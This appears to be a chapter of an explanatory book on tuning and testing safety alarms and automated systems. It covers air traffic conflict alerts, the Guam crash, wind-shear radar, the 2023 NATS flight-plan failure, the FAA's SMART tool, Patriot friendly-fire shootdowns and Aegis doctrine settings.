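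The short-term conflict alert, which US controllers call conflict alert, warns that two aircraft are about to get too close. At cruising heights, controllers normally keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose two aircraft are level at 35,000 feet, each flying at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. One is heading east and is 14 miles west of the point where their paths cross. The other is heading north and is 11 miles south of that point. If both keep going, they will be within five miles of each other in 70 seconds and will pass about two miles apart 24 seconds later.

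The timing of a conflict alert depends on how far ahead the computer predicts. Suppose two aircraft are 70 seconds from coming too close to each other. With a two-minute setting, the alert would have appeared 50 seconds ago. With a one-minute setting, it will appear in ten seconds. The longer setting gives controllers more time, but they routinely sort out crossings at that range, so many of the extra alerts would be about problems they had already solved.

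As with TCAS, aircraft that are about to level off cause many nuisance alerts. Some centres reduce these by giving the computer the altitude to which the controller has cleared each aircraft. But if the pilot then doesn't level off as instructed, the alert may come late, in a case where the controller badly needs it.

Eurocontrol's guidance recommends choosing the settings by experiment. Staff who know the airspace sort recorded encounters into five categories, from those that needed an alert to those where an alert would have been undesirable, with a last category for false encounters created by bad radar data. They then replay the recordings with different settings and count the alerts in each category. The trade-off is the same as in setting the threshold on a baggage scanner, except that each centre chooses its own settings and can change them later.

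### Guam

Korean Air Flight 801 was approaching Guam at night in rain on 6 August 1997. The part of the landing system that guides pilots down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, and they descended too early. The Boeing 747 hit Nimitz Hill about three miles short of the runway. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

Guam's minimum safe altitude warning system had produced so many nuisance alerts that FAA staff prepared new settings in 1993 to suppress them, according to the NTSB's 2000 report on the accident. The new settings, in use from February 1995, silenced the alarm within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered only 55 nautical miles, so the warning worked only in a ring one nautical mile wide over the sea, less than 4% of the original area.

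The software was working as configured, but controllers could not tell from the lack of an alarm whether the warning was inhibited or no aircraft was flying too low. An FAA evaluation in 1995 noted that the warning was inhibited, but nobody corrected it.

The NTSB calculated that with the original settings, the alarm would have sounded 64 seconds before the crash. The controller receiving it would already have handed the flight to the airport tower, so the warning would have had to pass to the tower controller and then to the crew. The board thought there was enough time for this. It mainly blamed the captain's handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to challenge it, but said the FAA had contributed to the crash by inhibiting the warning and managing the system poorly.

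After the accident, the FAA restored the warning on Guam and reviewed the settings at its other facilities. It also took control of changes to the settings away from individual facilities and had its flight inspection aircraft, which already checked radio beacons, test the warnings too. The flight tests are the most useful of these measures because they show whether an alarm sounds when a pilot deliberately flies too low, without relying on anyone to read the settings correctly.

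Guam's staff could probably have removed most of the nuisance alerts by using much smaller silent areas around the places that caused them, but this would have required local analysis and testing. A single large circle was quicker, and its harm was not visible until an aircraft flew too low inside it.

### Do controllers stop listening?

Managers in Guam silenced an alarm that had gone off too often. Controllers elsewhere might similarly have learned to ignore an alert that was usually wrong. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect and had found it among hospital staff and in laboratory experiments.

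In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested whether false alerts dull working controllers' reactions. They collected recordings of 495 conflict alerts from US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. They classified each alert as true or false from the aircraft's tracks, and checked whether and when the controller had changed an aircraft's path. About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres. This range let them test for the effect, because if it existed, controllers at centres with a higher share of false alerts should have missed more true alerts or reacted more slowly.

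Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts. Controllers at those centres did not take longer to respond, either. In many cases, the controller had already changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. The researchers concluded that the alert rules needed no major change, but suggested improving them for conflicts that are hard to picture from a radar display. In those conflicts, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but were less ready to act when it did.

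The study is good evidence because it looked at controllers handling real traffic and real alerts in their normal work, not in an experiment. But it compared only a few centres, so some other difference between the busier and quieter ones could have hidden an effect. It also covered only one kind of alert, in airspace where controllers usually have a minute or more to act.

The finding that controllers showed no cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore true ones, probably depends on two conditions. More than half the alerts were true, whereas a baggage screener might see half a million false alarms for every bomb. Controllers could also check an alert against the radar picture they were already watching, so they had evidence for dismissing it. If either condition fails, the effect may appear.

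A controller also has to see or hear the alert. Before the Überlingen collision, maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's screen, and nobody in the control room heard the audible one.

### A pass mark for wind

A microburst is a column of cold air that falls out of a storm cloud, hits the ground and spreads in every direction. An aircraft landing through it first meets a headwind, which lifts it, so the pilot may reduce power. Seconds later the headwind becomes a tailwind and the aircraft sinks, sometimes too low to recover. According to NASA, wind shear, a sudden change of wind such as this, caused or contributed to 26 major accidents to US airliners between 1964 and 1985, which killed 620 people in total.

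The first automatic wind-shear warning system used a handful of wind gauges around the airport. It compared each with a gauge in the centre and sounded an alarm if the two readings differed by more than about 15 knots. A microburst may be only a mile or two across, so it could easily fit between two gauges and go undetected. Ordinary gusts also set off false alarms.

Its successor, the Terminal Doppler Weather Radar, measures how fast raindrops and insects are moving towards or away from the radar. The software searches each beam for stretches where the wind speed changes as it would in air spreading outwards. It groups neighbouring stretches, discards groups that are too weak or too brief, and calculates how much airspeed an aircraft would lose. If the loss is 30 knots or more, the controller's display shows a microburst alert for the affected runway, and the controller reads it to the pilot.

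The FAA required the radar to detect at least 90% of microbursts, and no more than 10% of its alarms could be false. A baggage scanner's false alarm rate is instead the share of harmless bags that trigger an alarm. That measure wouldn't suit the radar, because harmless air can't be counted the way bags can. The FAA's measure is also more useful to pilots, because at least nine out of ten warnings are real if the radar meets the standard.

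To calculate either figure, the testers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had to know where the microbursts really were. Meteorologists went through recordings from test sites such as Denver, scan by scan, and marked every microburst they could find. A program then compared their marks with the software's alarms, counting a mark with no alarm as a miss and an alarm with no mark as a false alarm. The software met the standard, and most of the microbursts it missed were weak.

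This kind of scoring can't reveal microbursts that the radar missed if the experts look at the same radar data as the software. The laboratory partly dealt with this by comparing the radar with networks of wind gauges on the ground. Later studies found that detection was weaker at dry western airports such as Las Vegas, where microbursts carry little rain for a radar to pick up. A figure from one climate may therefore not hold in another, just as TCAS's risk ratio differs between American and European airspace.

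The prototype proved useful during a trial in Denver on 11 July 1988, when a severe microburst formed on the approach to the airport. Several United Airlines jets broke off their landings, and one came within about 100 feet of the ground.

The next fatal accident happened in July 1994 at Charlotte, North Carolina, where the radar had not yet been installed. A USAir DC-9 flew into a microburst, and 37 people died. The FAA had planned to install the radar earlier but had trouble acquiring the land.

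No US airliner has had a fatal microburst accident since 1994. Four well-known ones happened in the 20 years to 1994, in New York, New Orleans, Dallas and Charlotte. At that rate, about six more would have been expected in the 32 years since, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 600. Safety clearly improved, but the radar can't account for all of the improvement. In 1988 the FAA also ordered airlines to train pilots for wind shear and fit warning equipment on board, and all three measures spread at about the same time.

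A warning can still fail to prevent an accident if the crew try to land anyway. In 1999 an American Airlines jet ran off the runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, in a thunderstorm, killing 11 people. The controller had passed on wind shear alerts from the airport's wind gauges. The NTSB blamed the crew for continuing the approach and for not making sure the spoilers had come up after landing.

### One flight plan

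Controllers also depend on software other than warning systems. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single valid flight plan stopped the system that supplies British controllers with details of upcoming flights. More than 700,000 passengers suffered delays or cancellations.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross British airspace. Airlines send such plans to Eurocontrol, which checks them, adds extra points along the route and passes the original and expanded versions to the countries concerned. Software at NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, then has to extract the British part of the route:

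1. It finds where the expanded route enters and leaves British airspace.
2. It looks for the same two points in the original plan.
3. If the exit point isn't there, it tries the next point along the expanded route, and continues until one matches.

On this flight, neither the exit point nor the one after it appeared in the original plan. The software then searched the plan for DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. DVL is also the code for Devils Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain. The software wrongly matched DVL to Devils Lake, so it calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it.

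The programmers had designed the software to shut down if it couldn't resolve a situation, so that it would never send controllers unreliable data. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same program and shut down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

Controllers could still see and direct every aircraft, and NATS had about four hours of flight data stored. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the software normally handled several hundred. NATS therefore limited the number of flights from late morning. Engineers got the system running again in the afternoon, and the limits ended shortly after 6 p.m. By then, aircraft and crews were in the wrong places across Europe.

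The software worked in the narrow sense that it followed its rules and put no aircraft in danger. The mistake was in the requirement, which made the software stop reading all flight plans when it could not read one. Setting that plan aside for a person to examine would have protected controllers just as well. The backup did not help because it had the same fault.

Earlier experience could not have ruled this out. The software had processed about 15 million plans in five years without the problem occurring. By the 3/n rule, that record shows only, with 95% confidence, that such a failure happens less than once in 5 million plans. At 3 million plans a year, there could still be a shutdown as often as every 20 months.

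NATS corrected the software within days. Much of the harm came from the hours it took to understand the fault, and the independent review commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority and chaired by Jeff Halliwell focused mainly on this delay. After attempts to fix the system remotely failed, the on-call engineer took about an hour and a half to travel from home to the site. The manufacturer identified the cause soon after NATS contacted it, but by then more than four hours had passed since the shutdown.

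The final report, published in November 2024, put the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million and made 34 recommendations. It recommended that NATS review its contingency plans and its arrangements for having senior engineers on site, and call in suppliers sooner. It also recommended that airlines, airports and NATS rehearse such failures together, and that the regulator be given stronger powers to protect stranded passengers. Preparing for recovery was sensible because nobody can list every odd flight plan in advance, and an organisation can practise recovering from a shutdown without knowing what will cause it.

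### SMART

The FAA's newest traffic management software, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), also deals with plans rather than imminent collisions. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where there will be more flights than the system can handle. For example, if a block of airspace can take 40 flights in an hour and the forecast shows 52, SMART might suggest different routes or departure times for 12 of them.

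The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), promises to identify delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance". The contractor, Air Space Intelligence, will receive $875 million over 12 years for Flow Management Data and Services, a larger system that includes SMART.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The FAA announces the contract |
| 21 September | SMART starts work at three Washington-area airports |
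| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to suspend it |
| 10 November | The FAA extends it to all 22 en route centres |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for proof of validation |

A recommendation goes through several people before it affects an aircraft. Pope (2026) explains in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* that specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool in DC-area*.

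The FAA has published results for SMART but little about its testing. According to agency figures reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), SMART contributed to new routes for 180 flights in its first seven weeks. On average, these flights were 10 minutes shorter and used almost 80 gallons less fuel. SMART therefore contributed to fewer than four new routes a day, which saved about 30 hours of flying in total. The figures cover benefits but not safety, and they depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its old route, which nobody can observe.

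The FAA expanded SMART 50 days after its launch. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had said that 90 days of testing would precede any wider use, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Counted from the launch, the 90 days would have ended on 20 December.

In their October letter, the lawmakers had asked what standard SMART had to meet before its use expanded, how it would perform in severe weather or an equipment failure, and who would be accountable if a recommendation contributed to an accident (Ryan, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, 2026). The November announcement didn't address the questions about testing and training. Two weeks later, the House Democrats wrote that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" showing proper validation, in a letter quoted in Ryan's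 *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026). They also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. They had already requested an audit.

Opinion outside the FAA is mixed. The head of Airlines for America, which represents the large carriers, praised the programme in June, but airline officials told Politico in September that people had been "freaking out" over how deeply SMART would affect their operations. They calmed down when the FAA explained that its first use would be limited. Representative Don Beyer signed the October letter, but a week earlier he had said that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries, as Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

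Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reports that other critics think SMART won't solve the bigger difficulties in air traffic control. Recent accidents support them. The FAA's modernisation campaign followed the collision over the Potomac and one at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026, when a landing jet hit a fire engine that had been cleared to cross the runway. Both pilots died. According to Raw Story, the NTSB found that LaGuardia's runway safety system had given no alert. SMART would not have given one either, because it reschedules flights hours or days ahead.

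The officials are right that a bad recommendation from SMART is unlikely to cause a collision directly, since controllers would still separate the aircraft. But a bad forecast could send too many aircraft into one area and give controllers more work than they can safely do. Human reviewers protect against this only if they can notice that the forecast is wrong, for example by comparing it with a separate weather or traffic forecast.

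SMART should also be much easier to test than a collision alarm, because each congestion forecast can be compared with the actual traffic, usually within days. The FAA could have run SMART in the background for a few months and published how often it was right. Piedmont tested TCAS in a similar way in 1981, hiding the display from its pilots. The lack of published results for SMART is therefore harder to excuse than for a system that guards against rare accidents.

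On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide. The agency ruled out SMART as a cause, saying that the software doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. For the same reason, a SMART failure today should do little harm. But the FAA intends the larger system to become the "technological backbone" of its command centre, and the House Democrats have asked what would keep traffic moving if the software failed.

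## Why did Patriot shoot down friendly aircraft?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. Each time, the system had wrongly reported an incoming missile. The soldiers at the consoles had little time and little other information, and their training had taught them to trust the computer. Twelve years earlier, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a rounding error had kept a Patriot battery from firing at a real missile.

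### Two modes

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers, and about six batteries make up a battalion. When the radar detects an object, the computer tracks it and compares its height, speed and direction with stored descriptions of aircraft, ballistic missiles and other threats. One such threat is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so endangers the battery itself.

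The battery also sends out an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer shows that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is much less informative, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment will reply. The computer displays its classification as a symbol on the crew's screen.

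What Patriot does next depends on its mode. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation on which the two modes would be roughly levels 5 and 6, so a difference of about one level determines whether the system fires when the crew do nothing.

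One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard tracked there would have been hostile, and a single missile that got through could have destroyed a city. Patriot operates in the lower atmosphere, which is full of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq began firing Scud ballistic missiles.

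### A tenth of a second

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how its computer converted time.

After the radar picks up an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks. It then examines only a small window, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appears inside the window, the computer confirms it as a Scud and can engage it.

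The system's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless string of digits, as a third is in decimal. Patriot's computer kept only 24 bits of the string, which made every tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the total error was about a third of a second.

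| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts are for a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. Officials told GAO that Patriot would lose a Scud once the window had shifted by half its width, which took about 20 hours. The window must therefore have been about 275 metres wide. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its window had shifted by about two and a half times its width.

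Patriot's prediction depended on the time between two looks at a target, so its old clock error would have cancelled out if it had affected both times equally. Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained in SIAM News in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine during an upgrade but had not used it everywhere. The partial fix made the fault worse because the program was now subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

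The Army had designed Patriot for Europe, where a battery would stay in one place for only a few hours and shoot at aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour. At that speed, the clock error after four hours would have shifted the window by about nine metres, which is harmless. In the Gulf, batteries guarded fixed sites for days against targets more than twice as fast. A tester following the original requirements would have had no reason to leave the system on for 100 hours.

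Israeli crews noticed the problem first. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders did not attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the data they sent to the US Army on 11 February showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Programmers released a correction on 16 February, but wartime transport delayed it, and it reached Dhahran ten days later, the day after the attack.

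In the meantime, crews could simply restart the computer, which set the clock back to zero and took at most 90 seconds. On 21 February, the office in charge of Patriot warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long that was. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long.

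An order to restart every eight hours would probably have let the battery track the Scud, but Patriot might still have missed. The Army and outside scientists argued for years about how many Scuds Patriot had hit in 1991. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews that dispute. The Army itself had few doubts, and Hawley writes that it came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and began to rely on the automatic mode without good reason.

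### A descending Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at nearly 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

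The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a track appeared on their screen, marked as an anti-radiation missile and heading straight for them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

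The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a fighter descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would have missed any missile that Iraq had acquired in secret, but fewer friendly aircraft would have met them.

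Several other things could have saved the Tornado:

| Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply (Mode 4) | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning |
| Unencrypted IFF reply (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Information from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
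| A safe route home | The route took no account of where the Patriot batteries were |
| The crew's judgement | Training had covered generic threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms |

These protections were less independent than they look. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which may be why it never got the Mode 1 codes. If the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, the codes would not have helped anyway. The Tornado's crew could follow the procedures for a failed IFF only if they knew theirs had failed.

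*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, says that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed on both points but also blamed the rules, the missile criteria and the training. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, because some aircraft in a large air campaign will always have a broken IFF. The board's reviewer also asked for an IFF check after every take-off. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before take-off, but there was no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission.

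Breaking Defense, a military news site, says that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but the British summary says that the crew launched the missile, so it is unclear which mode this battery was in. The mode may not have mattered much, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew asked for permission to fire at an anti-radiation missile would probably have given it.

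### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley says they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a newer type of missile that searches for its target with its own sensor as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile, and the PAC-3 hit Lieutenant Nathan White's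 F/A-18.

The standby order had changed the meaning of "ready" from a state of preparation to permission to fire for a battery in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, someone would still have had to authorise the launch.

Central Command's account is different. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile and told the command centre, which agreed. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered two launches.

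Central Command did not explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. In Hawley's account, the track was not the aircraft's, which would explain the mistake. Hawley studied the incidents for the Army, but his account is a recollection published 14 years later. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

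In either version, the second battery's report was weak confirmation. The false alarms at NORAD had ended quickly because officers could check one kind of sensor against another. The two Patriot batteries used the same radar design and the same software, which both crews had learned to believe, so interference or a flaw in the criteria could have caused the same error in both.

The investigators also disagreed about blame. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation he thought was based on hindsight. But Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

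### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job of stopping missiles well in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Batteries fired at all nine, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. These missiles were slower than the Scuds fired in 1991 and did not break up in flight, so they were easier targets.

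In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged. Two of Patriot's eleven targets (18%) were friendly. As with bombs in luggage, when real threats are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. The table varies the number of enemy missiles but keeps the numbers of flights and mistakes the same. The third row shows what actually happened, and the other rows are hypothetical.

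| Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of targets that were friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |

Patriot's automatic mode was designed for a mass attack, in which two mistakes would have been a very small share of its targets, though they would still have killed three people. But Patriot had only nine missiles to engage, so to keep mistakes below 1% of its targets, it would have had to shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 450,000 flights. Its actual rate was one per 20,500, although two incidents are too few for a precise estimate.

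Patriot's error rate looks far lower when measured against the number of chances it had to make a mistake. About 60 batteries were monitoring the sky, and the Defense Science Board estimated they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two mistakes in two million observations, for example, would be an error rate of one in a million.

No peacetime exercise could have measured a rate like that. By the 3/n rule, the Army would have needed about 61,500 friendly flights past its batteries without a mistake to show that the rate was below one in 20,500. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, concluded in its report for 2005 that testing a whole battalion required simulators that load it with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". Simulation is a sensible approach, but someone still has to decide how many of the simulated aircraft have a broken IFF.

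One underlying fault, the poor performance of Mode 4, had already shown up in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. The board also thought that people overestimated how much information air defence systems shared. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably match or share their tracks, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot was itself misidentified in a third incident, when a US F-16 pilot mistook a battery for an enemy one and fired on it, though nobody was hurt.

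### A warning from 1992

Hawley was not surprised by the losses. In studies from the late 1970s until Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley and colleagues had found evidence that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its rules were "brittle", working in clear cases but failing in ambiguous ones. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, and Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution. Its main point was that automation turns operators into supervisors, who then lose track of the situation and let their skills decay.

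According to Hawley, the Army ignored the 1992 paper and later operational tests in which similar incidents occurred. It also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. After 2003, an Army investigator told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Outsiders cannot fully check this claim, because the version Hawley and colleagues published in 2005 also discusses the 2003 war. Hawley also admits that specialists can predict what kinds of errors will occur, but not when or how many.

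In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at staying vigilant in these conditions and that nobody should design a system that depends on it. He also concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An operator who can't tell when the computer is wrong has no grounds for objecting, so even in semi-automatic mode the operator's approval becomes a formality.

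Army investigators criticised the training of Patriot crews for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews passed by following the procedure correctly, and the procedure for an incoming missile was to fire. Unlike air traffic controllers, who can check an alert against their radar picture, Patriot crews relied mostly on the computer's interpretation and had been given little practice in questioning it.

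Nobody has tested Hawley's conclusion by giving the same ambiguous tracks to well-trained and poorly trained crews. Better training alone might not have saved the Tornado, because the crew would still have had only one minute, no IFF reply and no link to the wider air picture. But a more expert crew would have been more likely to know that friendly aircraft came home that way and that the computer made this kind of mistake.

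### Why the automatic mode stayed

The case for automation is the speed of ballistic missiles. A Scud travels at 3,750 miles an hour, according to GAO, or about 100 kilometres a minute. In that minute, a battery has to classify the missile, predict where it will land, choose a launcher and fire early enough to intercept it. If twenty arrived together, a crew approving each shot would fall behind. Hawley, the best-known critic of how the Army used the automatic mode, still thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such an attack. He warns that crews can also trust a system too little.

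Automation also helps a battery hold its fire. A Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that batteries had left another six Iraqi missiles alone because of where the missiles were predicted to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

The Scud at Dhahran killed 28 people, more than nine times as many as Patriot killed by mistake in 2003. If one of the nine missiles had hit a crowded barracks, more people would probably have died in the war without Patriot than with it. This is a good argument for having Patriot, but it does not justify criteria that classified a fighter as an anti-radiation missile. The Army could have narrowed the criteria without slowing its response to ballistic missiles.

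After the second loss, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took the opposite course and barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that this is often impractical against a ballistic missile because there isn't enough time to ask. The rule had no effect on the rest of the campaign, since Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to engage. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

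The Defense Science Board recommended more human control within the battery, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and a proper repair of Mode 4. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion headquarters and software that better identifies and classifies what the radar detects.

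Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classification. But courses are not much longer than before, and soldiers still move to other jobs before they become really proficient. Hawley contrasts Patriot units with organisations that stay reliable in dangerous work, such as the Navy's nuclear submarine and aircraft carrier crews. The Navy also kept people more firmly in charge of Aegis. In operational tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still happened, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had never practised.

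## Did keeping the crew in charge of Aegis prevent mistakes?

The Navy trains Aegis crews to identify aircraft themselves, and the captain normally decides whether to fire. Crews have still made two serious mistakes. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, although the ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing normally. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter after weeks of trouble with the equipment that should have identified it as friendly.

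### Rules a captain can switch on

Aegis can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). In the ship's combat information centre, sailors at consoles label each track as friendly, unknown or hostile. The captain can hand parts of this work to the computer by switching on rules, which the Navy calls doctrine.

Each rule has conditions and an action. For example, with invented numbers, a captain might have the computer label a track hostile if it is within 30 nautical miles, is flying faster than 500 knots below 500 feet, and gives no friendly IFF reply. The computer then checks every track against the rule. As with Patriot, the main reason for automating is speed, since a missile flying just above the waves may come over the horizon only 90 seconds from the ship.

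*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares these settings with Patriot's modes.

| Aegis setting | What the computer does | What the crew must do | Nearest Patriot mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Identify it and fire | Manual identification |
| Identification doctrine | Also labels it friendly, unknown or hostile | Decide whether to fire, and do so | Automatic identification |
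| Auto SM | Picks out threats and alerts the crew | Fire | Semi-automatic |
| Auto-Special | Picks out threats and fires | Nothing, but they can stop it | Automatic |

Only Auto-Special lets Aegis fire a missile without human action. A ship's overall weapon posture is a further safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Battle Group Operations*, a Navy course slide, warns students that no weapon can fire in postures 1, 2 or 3 until an operator takes further steps.

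The Navy updates the Aegis software roughly every four years, and DOT&E reports on the upgrades. But testing the software does not necessarily test the settings a captain chooses. Ten rules that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, even before anyone changes a speed limit or redraws an area. Public documents contain little about how the Navy tests a particular combination. A sensible test would be to replay recorded air traffic and see which aircraft the rules label hostile, much as Eurocontrol recommends for controllers' alarms.

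The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) reports that the crew of the Vincennes held three exercises on when they were allowed to fire, and launched two practice missiles successfully. In a mock attack near an air base in the Philippines, they had to pick out the attackers among ordinary air traffic. They missed two exercises designed for the Persian Gulf because the ship left for the region at short notice. The investigators judged the training adequate, but recommended that future missile exercises include some target drones flying along airliner routes with airliner codes. Such exercises would have been good practice for the situation the crew faced on 3 July, when they shot down the Iran Air flight.

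### Similar machines, different habits

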